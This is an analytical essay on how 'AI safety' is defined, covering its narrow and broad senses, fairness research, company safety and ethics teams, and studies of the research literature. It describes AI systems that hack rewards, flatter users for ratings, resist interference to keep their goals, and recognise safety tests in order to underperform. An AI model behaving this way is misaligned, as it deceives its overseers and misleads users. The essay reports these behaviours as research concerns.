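# What counts as AI safety, and whether social-impact teams last inside AI companies

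## Where the term came from and who does the work

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. In its broad sense, the term covers any harm an AI system can cause, from an unfair refusal of a loan to a weapon built with its help. In its narrow sense, it covers only catastrophe from highly capable systems, up to human extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that writers on the subject often assume the narrow sense. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research on AI's downstream impacts alongside research on loss of human control.

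The large AI companies have hired people for both kinds of work, and several have later dissolved the teams they built. This raises the questions of what "AI safety" covers, and which of the work under it keeps its staff, funding and freedom to publish once it gets in the way of a product. The answers are connected because a company that defines the term also decides which of its teams count as doing safety.

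### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The narrow sense began with people thinking about hypothetical machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to design an AI that would benefit people and keep doing so after improving itself far beyond human ability. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail in the long run.

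Two years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a system would probably be powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering with it. It would also have reason to keep its original goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Everybody would therefore have to live with whatever goal its makers gave it first. If a well-meaning team mistakenly gave it the goal of making paperclips, it would start turning the earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom still favoured building a superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible, because he thought it could remove other threats to humanity.

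Bostrom and Yudkowsky both treated discrimination by machines as part of their subject. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter they had drafted by 2011, opens with the example of a bank whose mortgage algorithm is not given applicants' race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants, perhaps because it has picked up on their addresses. The chapter then turns to general AI, where engineers cannot list in advance the situations the system will meet, whereas the designer of a toaster more or less can.

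AI safety gained money and wider support around 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico that January as a landmark. The same year, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) notes that the field was also heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews critics' long-standing complaint that these ties made people in the field think alike and shut out other voices.

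In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the subject into ordinary machine-learning research. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that talk of superintelligence tended towards speculation, and wrote instead about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office:

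- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should bin a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
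- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these problems is easy to fix. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the robot could break countless other things. Penalising every change to the room would be worse, since the robot would resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but noted that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

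*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put fairness, privacy, abuse and the economic effects of AI near the end, under related problems, and called that work urgent. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) said more plainly that the paper's five problems were long-term questions and minor at the time. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching that summer's White House symposia on AI and hearing researcher after researcher insist that talks should stick to short-term issues.

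The cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave "safety" two meanings. A robot that breaks a vase has an ordinary product fault, but the same mechanism in a far more powerful system leads to Bostrom's paperclip factory, a connection Roytburg and Miller also make. Readers with either concern could accept the paper, which probably helped it spread and also left the word "safety" vague.

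### Advertisements, risk scores and the fairness conferences

The other lineage started from systems already in use. Latanya Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, found that a search for her own name brought up an ad suggesting she had an arrest record, though the company behind the ad had no such record for her. She then searched for 2,184 names of real people, whose first names were given mostly to black or mostly to white babies, and logged the ads on two websites. Names such as DeShawn and Jermaine drew the word "arrest" in 81 to 86 percent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. The figures for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma were 23 to 29 percent on the first site and 0 to 60 percent on the second. The advertiser said it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, so Sweeney could not determine how far Google's software was passing on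 the prejudices of the people who used it.

By the end of 2014 the subject had a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the workshop's programme, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas cited growing anxiety about automated decisions in employment, education and policing. NeurIPS lists among the workshop's questions how to define fairness formally and whether a classifier can be freed of its biases and stay accurate.

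A case in May 2016, a month before the cleaning robot example appeared, showed how hard those questions are. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the risk scores that a commercial program had given defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. Of those who were not, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. A published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, called the statistics faulty and denied that they showed bias in the program.

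Part of this dispute is mathematical. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so such a score indicated about the same risk for either group. But ProPublica's tables also imply that 51 percent of all black defendants reoffended, by this measure, against 39 percent of all white defendants. When reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score cannot indicate the same risk for both and also wrongly flag and wrongly clear people at the same rates in both. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, however carefully the score is programmed.

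The workshop grew into a conference, now called ACM FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), in February 2018 at New York University. The organisers expected more than 450 people, and Sweeney gave a keynote. Safety research in the narrow sense was slower to build such institutions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* found in 2021 that the field still had no independent conference.

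By then the two fields explained AI failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a system of people and software that repeats old injustices at scale. The fields also approach "alignment" differently. Companies use the word in its usual sense, to mean technical work to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whereas ethics researchers want to know whose goals those are.

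### One chatbot, several kinds of team

A company might sell a companion chatbot that has a name, stores what users say about their week and replies at three in the morning. Some users would be lonely adults, and some would be teenagers who lied about their age.

Trust and safety teams work closest to the product, finding and stopping abuse of it once it is on sale. At a chatbot company, they would review user reports, conversations about suicide, and accounts that try to get sexual material out of the chatbot. They could ask for age checks, a block on certain requests, or a rule that shows users a crisis line.

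AI ethics, which companies often call "responsible AI", is the research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability, privacy and power. A responsible AI team might test whether the bot recognises distress as reliably in dialect or Spanish as in standard English. It might also ask what happens to thousands of confessions, and press the company to keep them away from advertisers.

Social-impact work studies what AI does to people and institutions, including discrimination, jobs, elections, mental health and dependence. Here the obvious study would follow users for six months to see whether they end up with more human company or less. If they end up with less, the team could ask for a limit on session length, or for an end to the messages meant to bring users back after a day away. Either change would probably cost the company revenue.

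An alignment team would study the model rather than the user's social life. If the company trains the bot on users' ratings, and flattery earns good ratings, the bot learns to flatter. This is reward hacking, the same problem as the robot that turns off its vision. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates that problem and the other four in a discussion of assistants. The remedy would be a different training signal. The social-impact team may well be studying the same flattery by measuring its effects on people.

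Catastrophic-risk research covers mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control and human extinction, so it has little bearing on loneliness. Staff who do this work would focus on the general-purpose model underneath the character. They would ask whether someone could get usable instructions for making a pathogen by presenting the request as role-play, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If the answers were bad, they could ask the company to delay the release, which would cost it more than almost any other request.

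People often divide this work into near-term and long-term, but the labels fit badly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) gives the usual meanings. Near-term issues are fairly well understood and have concrete examples. Long-term issues may arise far in the future from much more advanced systems, though the report also includes long-run effects on race relations and power. These definitions mix how soon a harm comes with how well people understand it. Prunkl (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the labels ambiguous and inconsistent, and proposed four separate dimensions instead. The chatbot example supports her criticism. Olah classed reward hacking as a long-term question in 2016, but a chatbot that flatters users for better ratings is already doing it. Most people would call dependence on a companion chatbot a present harm, but its full effects could take decades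 to appear.

### What a team needs, and who can take it away

All these teams need salaries, computing power, data and permission to publish, and a team inside a company isn't entitled to any of them.

Outside funders sometimes pay for the work. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano of Berkeley, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with five others. Company staff depend on a budget set by an executive, and a new executive or poor quarterly results can end it. Companies also fund work outside their own teams. Google and Facebook helped fund the 2018 fairness conference, where one of the two keynote speakers was the woman who had studied Google's advertisements. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft compare arrangements like this with medicine, where conflicts of interest are a familiar worry when a firm funds the evaluation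 of its own products.

Computing power matters most to alignment and catastrophic-risk teams, because they have to train and probe large models on the same scarce chips the company wants for its next release. Whoever allocates the chips can keep a team from doing its work by giving it too few, without dismissing anyone.

Social-impact researchers usually need fewer chips, but they need to see how people use the product. Sweeney needed only a search box. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request in a state with strong open-records laws. Such laws cover a sheriff's office's files but not a private firm's chat logs, so the people best placed to learn whether a companion bot makes its users lonelier mostly work for the company. Its lawyers and privacy staff can deny them access to the logs too.

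Amodei and colleagues ended their paper by thanking Google Brain for "encouraging us to publish". University researchers don't often need their employer's support to publish, but companies commonly require staff to clear a paper with managers, and sometimes with lawyers or the press office. Any of them may ask for changes, delay the paper or block it.

Much then depends on whether safety or impact work is done by a separate team or embedded, meaning done by staff within the product or model-development groups. A separate team has its own head and agenda and reports outside the groups that build products, so it can tell those groups things they would prefer not to hear. But it is also a single budget item that one executive can cut. Embedded staff catch problems early and are harder to cut as a block, but a bad finding would delay the launch of the manager who writes their performance reviews.

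## The arguments over what AI safety should cover

Whether a company should keep separate teams for safety and for ethics depends partly on what "safety" covers, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some include every harm from AI, some only catastrophes, and some only what safety engineers already meant by the word. Critics ask who gets to decide, and whether "safety" is the right frame. Others think researchers don't really fall into two opposing camps.

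### Any harm from AI

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?* They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of how large the harm is, when it occurs or what methods the researcher uses.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with this when asked, but argue that the same people often act on a narrower idea. They distinguish the "manifest" concept people believe they are applying from the "operative" one that guides what they do. For example, if a doorman says he turns away only drunks but also turns away anyone in trainers, his manifest rule is about drink alone, while his operative rule also covers shoes.

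Harding and Kirk-Giannini take their evidence from the field's descriptions of itself. Wikipedia's entry defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and said the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. In a 2021 research agenda, researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI promised to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Because these examples are hand-picked, they show that respected people use the narrower concept, but not how many do.

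One argument for including present harms in AI safety is that they can have the same causes as the dangers the field already covers. A language model can produce hate speech for the same reason it can produce bomb instructions, which is what was in its training text. Most safety experiments also use models that already exist. If only future catastrophes count, two papers could report the same experiment, and only the one that included a claim that the results will carry over to later systems would be safety research.

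Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would prevent more harm. They imagine three research communities. One backs whatever should reduce harm the most, another gives priority to future catastrophes, and the third backs only engineering. The first should do best because it never rejects a more effective project because of its type. Work on preventing extinction would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect it would not.

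The result of this comparison follows almost entirely from its assumptions. The unrestricted community does well because its imaginary funders judge every project by the harm it is expected to prevent, and adopting a broad definition wouldn't create such funders. There is no agreed way to weigh a slightly smaller chance of extinction against ten thousand fairer loan decisions. A company that adopted the broad definition would still have to set priorities, and its executives might favour whatever customers were complaining about.

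Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from their definition that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But hospitals have separate departments for heart surgery and cancer treatment, even though both are medicine. A shared purpose is a good reason for teams to read each other's work, but a weaker reason to put them under the same manager.

Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, because such questions are not naturally about reducing harm. They also exclude work that aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and research on using AI to help people flourish. A social-impact team that studied new forms of political representation could therefore fall outside even this definition of safety.

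### Extinction under its own name

Yudkowsky took the opposite view in comments to the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He asked for one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AIs to make fair loans, because he thought people usually think better about different problems when they keep them apart. The loan example supports his case, since a bank can compare its approval rates, correct the software and check again next quarter, while a loss of control over a very capable system might not allow a second attempt.

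Albergotti also pointed to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects people from physical harm at work. He asked readers to imagine that it had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions as well. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee that March feared that conservatives would come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI" if "safety" covered both bioweapons and content moderation.

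Yudkowsky went further and guessed that people working on bias were deliberately broadening the meaning of "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence for this in the article, and the term's history counts against it, because people worried about extinction had helped to broaden it themselves. Around 2015, some of them adopted "AI safety" partly because it also covered problems like preventing self-driving car crashes, which made their own concern look more respectable. Once the term had become vague, they coined "AI existential safety" and turned to "alignment" for the problem of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals.

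Since then, "safety" and "alignment" have nearly swapped meanings. A researcher who isn't worried about extinction may now convey that by saying he does alignment, not safety, whereas a few years ago he might have said he did safety, not alignment. New names for the narrow project have soon taken on broader meanings, perhaps because other people adopt any word that attracts attention and money.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that "safety" had been broad from the start. In her account, academics and companies' trust and safety teams did the founding work, and the British government later tried to narrow its scope. In Albergotti's own account, a small group had used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks for most of the previous decade, while people working on bias thought of themselves as a separate field. Both accounts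 can be true, because Nelson was describing work to make algorithms safe, whatever people called it, while Albergotti was describing how people used the phrase.

Yudkowsky's argument that the two projects should have separate names is stronger than his claim to the name "safety." Separate names would not remove the causes that the two projects' problems share. The flattering companion chatbot, for example, would still be a problem for both.

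### What safety engineers mean by the word

Engineers who work on reactors, railways and aircraft defined safety long before either group did. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses their definition as a baseline. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It is rarely zero, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable for a given use.

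Fearnley and Habli concluded that people writing about AI had stretched this definition in two directions. They borrowed the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used bullying as an example. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. Its meaning later spread vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unkind act, and horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or sending threats online.

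For AI, the vertical axis runs from severe harm to mild harm. Safety engineers traditionally counted death, injury and serious psychological damage such as trauma. Researchers now also count anxiety caused by a manipulative chatbot, or low mood after hours on a social media feed. The horizontal axis runs from familiar kinds of harm to new ones. Fearnley and Habli put systemic injustice on this axis, such as hiring software that disadvantages women or propaganda that weakens democracy. They also put existential risk there, so by this measure both camps have broadened the meaning of "safety".

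Fearnley and Habli did not say whether stretching the meaning of "safety" was good or bad overall. One benefit they saw is that when the word can mean many things, a developer has to spell out which harms its safety case covers and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On the costs, they quoted the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

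It is odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since death is already at the top of the engineers' list and extinction would be the death of everyone. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is true of some scenarios. The other scenarios differ from familiar harms in the evidence available, because a machine that does not yet exist has no accident records. Two traditions may also have ended up using the same word, rather than a single concept spreading as "creep" suggests. Yudkowsky was writing in 2001 about machines that improve themselves, not about valves and brakes.

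The baseline may be too narrow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work in system safety, a discipline that already covers political processes, managers' attitudes and the effects of the law. In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system, including its people, and reliable parts do not guarantee it. A facial recognition program that identifies people almost perfectly can help someone persecute them. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots are trained for sudden changes.

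Dobbe concluded that no AI model is safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. On a strict reading, a company that sells one model to millions of customers could not call that model safe, but it could still test for faults that would be dangerous in almost any use.

Some engineers accuse AI companies of misusing the word "safety", which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) called "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Alignment researchers study whether a system does what its makers intend, but safety engineers also have to consider the consequences when it does, because the intended purpose may be dangerous.

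Khlaaf and Myers West also objected that the companies' safety documents lack numbers. In other industries, a protective system at the highest of four standard levels must fail less than once in every ten thousand times it is needed. The AI documents give no such figure for the "large-scale catastrophe" that models are supposed not to cause. Khlaaf and Myers West also would not let the companies choose the figure. They cited Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

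*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) made a similar point using the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which a society's current values determine which risks are tolerable. AI companies set their own thresholds and check that the model stays within them. Singhal called this security, meaning enforcing a boundary that its owner set. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but people's safety from guns depends on laws, training and norms.

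The demand for public thresholds seems to me only partly right as an engineering matter. A number is useful when failures are frequent enough to count, but nobody has a failure rate for models that might deceive their developers. If a regulator insisted on one, companies would probably either invent a figure or be unable to release anything.

### Whose safety

Other critics focus more on who gets to impose a definition of AI safety than on which definition is correct. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind this spending was inadequate. They wanted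 a "sociotechnical" one, which would study AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared two American documents. The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls for independent audits and treats discrimination as a safety problem. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang called safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to work together without agreeing on what it means.

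The loose use of the term "AI safety" can hide the question of whose safety is meant, and talk of risks to humanity as a whole doesn't mention individual victims. Wang recalled a speech from around the time of the 2023 summit in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Harris asked whether that was not "existential for her".

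Silva (2026) took this argument further in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that whoever defines safety decides whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Racism against black people justified slavery and colonialism, which were catastrophes by any ordinary measure, yet AI safety researchers usually classify racism as a fairness problem. Silva also repeated other scholars' claim that the ideas behind the safety movement descend from eugenics. Even if true, this would not settle whether a very capable system could escape human control. The argument about classification is stronger because it doesn't depend on where the movement's ideas came from or on anyone's motives.

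A researcher in the narrow tradition could answer that extinction would kill the woman in Harris's example too. The strength of that answer depends on the evidence that extinction is likely, and much of the disagreement is about that evidence.

Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden the safety agenda. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, advised people concerned with present harms not to work under that label. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which tried to protect black Americans from white mobs by promising freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence look legitimate, and reform came to mean modernising the police. Chen feared that "safe AI" would similarly produce audits and reporting rules without addressing constant surveillance or the weakening of workers.

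The analogy doesn't show that campaigners would win more without the word. Audits can also lead to larger questions, as ProPublica's study of risk scores did. But Chen's advice is surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's. Each wants to pursue their own cause under its own name and suspects that a shared name would mainly help someone else.

### Whether there are two sides at all

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first posted December 2023) argues against dividing views on AI into two camps. In the stereotypes it describes, people in the "ethics" camp care about present social harms and dismiss recent AI progress as hype, while people in the "alignment" camp care about extinction and see it as a technical problem. Many people fit neither stereotype, including open-source developers, libertarians and much of the world outside rich countries. People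 on both the political left and right also worry about uncontrollable AI.

Bristow and colleagues worried that the stereotypes would come true, because when people sort themselves into opposing groups, each group loses the members who could vouch for the other. They suggested that researchers say publicly when they agree with the other side. They also listed what the groups share, including support for regulation, a belief that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and a fear that design flaws built in today will be hard to reverse.

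The differences they list limit the argument. People near the "Alignment" stereotype generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people near the "Ethics" stereotype think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The first group also tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second gives priority to those who are worst off now. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in ten would not agree on a budget with someone who puts it at one in a million, even if their discussion were civil.

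Cooperation is still possible. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) brought together people from several positions, including Kirk-Giannini and Thorburn, to write a *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, and found significant overlap in the outcomes they wanted. But people who volunteer for a joint agenda are the most likely to agree. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed 95.4 percent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field. They made the more modest proposal of connecting the fields on particular problems, such as understanding how a model reasons, without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies.

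Bristow and colleagues also suggested that institutions could settle disputes over priorities by giving different concerns to different teams. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to give them to one team instead. Both papers favour cooperation, so a company that decides to be less tribal still has to choose between separate teams and a merged one.

### Three cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to specific cases, so the table applies each one to three. In the first, a hiring tool trained on a firm's past decisions ranks women below equally qualified men. In the second, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him messages through his router, and the chatbot plays along until he stops sleeping. In the third, a model recognises a safety test and deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. Most defenders of these definitions do not discuss the cases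 in this form.

| Position | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that feeds a delusion | Model that deceives its testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Narrow | Another field's problem | Another field's problem, though the cause may be an alignment fault | Central to safety |
| Engineering, on Fearnley and Habli's baseline | Outside safety | Safety if it risks severe psychological injury | No harm yet, but it spoils the evidence for other safety claims |
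| Critical | Safety for Lazar and Nelson; for Chen, also a question of power at work | Safety, including the company's reasons for keeping him talking | Safety, including the choices of the people who built it |
| Plural | Mostly work for ethics researchers | Work for both fields | Mostly work for alignment researchers |

The positions differ most over the hiring tool. Work on it could compete for safety funding under the broad definition, while Yudkowsky would send the researchers to a different funder. Even the engineers disagree, because Dobbe treats technology that reliably marginalises people as a grave safety concern. The broad definition covers work to correct the rankings, but not necessarily work to compensate the women the firm has already rejected.

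Inside an AI company, whether a problem is labelled "safety" can determine whether anyone has to act on it. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards when a model crosses one. Silva found that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination. Under most frameworks, then, a researcher who showed that a model ranked women lower would have no threshold to invoke. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Discrimination law applies whatever the company calls the problem, but often only after someone has lost a job and complained.

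In the chatbot case, the engineering verdict depends on when the case is assessed. On the first evening, the man has suffered nothing that Fearnley and Habli's baseline counts as harm, but a month later he may have a severe psychological injury. A safety engineer would probably say the risk existed from the start, since Guide 51 expects designers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and some users will predictably be unwell.

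Whether this case is labeled AI safety would also affect its funding. A funder interested only in catastrophe might pay to change the training that taught the chatbot to agree with people, because the same fault could matter in a more powerful system, but it would have little reason to pay for a long study of the chatbot's users. It is also unclear who would have the authority to act. Trust and safety teams look for abuse, and this man hasn't abused anything. Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, but his case would not meet the usual thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

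The deceptive model has hurt nobody, but it has the most authoritative backing as a safety concern. Singhal points out that OpenAI's framework tracks whether models can undermine their safeguards, and that Google DeepMind's addresses models that might interfere with their operators. Even safety engineers who dislike talk of rogue machines have a reason to care, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test invalidates every safety argument that relies on that test. Volkswagen made its emissions results worthless this way by fitting cars with software that recognised the tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

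California's law on frontier AI makes some deception by a model a "critical safety incident". According to Singhal, the deception must subvert the developer's controls and materially raise catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such evaluations. A model that sabotaged an ordinary chemistry test might still qualify. Singhal objects that the definition mentions the model and the evaluator but not anyone else who prompted, configured or deployed the system.

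## How divided the research is, and whether one concern crowds out the other

Counting who writes papers with whom can partly show whether safety and ethics researchers form two camps. Several researchers have also sorted papers by topic to see what each field studies. Their results depend heavily on which papers they classified as safety research.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve AI conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept any paper that matched a list of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or a list of 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard the many papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 44.6 percent matched only safety terms, 45.9 percent only ethics terms and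 9.5 percent both.

Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If people had chosen collaborators regardless of field, the share would have been about half.

The 83.1 percent figure probably leaves out many people. About 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were classed as mixed because their work matched terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller put the in-group share at 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, which gives exactly 83.1 percent overall if the sum includes only collaborations within safety, within ethics, or directly between them. So specialists mostly work with others in their field, but about half of the regular authors aren't specialists. However, a single mention of "misinformation" in an abstract could move a safety researcher into the mixed group.

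The links between the fields also seem to depend on a few people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, roughly 45 people, sat on 58 percent of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 1 percent still sat on 52.9 percent. Most of the dependence therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network, not from the divide between safety and ethics.

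Co-authorship distances between researchers also suggest a modest gap. A chain of co-authors connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But it connected only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other by this measure. Co-authorship also misses people who use each other's work without writing together.

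### What each field studies

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro focused more on the content of the papers, especially whether safety research deals with racism. They used a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was assigned to ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A second DeepSeek model checked the candidates again with more detailed instructions and confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

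Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because companies use much the same one in their frontier safety frameworks to decide when they must act.

The number of papers on safety in this sense grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers, and overtook the number on ethics. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 percent of safety abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focused on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

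The instructions told the models to classify social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. Silva and Oduro therefore warn that the finding that race research belongs to ethics is "partly true by construction", and they do not rest their argument on it.

To get around this, Silva and Oduro offer three measures meant to be independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers are published. The first is less independent than intended, because the sorting rule had already put most papers that mention race under ethics. The vocabulary measure is better, though it also relies on the judgement of a language model that had just read the same definitions. The publication measure is the most convincing, because no model decided where papers appeared.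 Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 percent of the whole corpus.

Several papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. The papers treated this as an ethics problem, although a safety measure had caused the harm.

### How the definition shapes the count

Silva and Oduro also re-sorted papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified, a rare direct test of how much the definition matters. The two classifications matched for 81 percent of the ethics papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro kept only 27 percent in that category and moved most of the rest to reliability or general machine learning. People using the two studies' definitions are therefore mostly talking about different papers when they refer to "the safety field".

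A third count, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gave yet another picture of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They ended the search in November 2023, added papers by following references from eleven influential works, then read the remaining papers and removed those that gave no safety motive.

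They sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training labels are wrong. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, deliberate attacks and unsafe exploration. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on machines that resist correction and on superintelligence. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that only a very small fraction of the papers explicitly addressed extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes.

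The search terms produced part of this breadth. Statisticians and engineers have used "robust" for decades, so searching for it was bound to bring in work on noisy data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most preprints and company reports and all online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The breadth they found is mainly in engineering topics. A paper on racial stereotypes in chatbots would not have come up unless it also contained one of the three search words.

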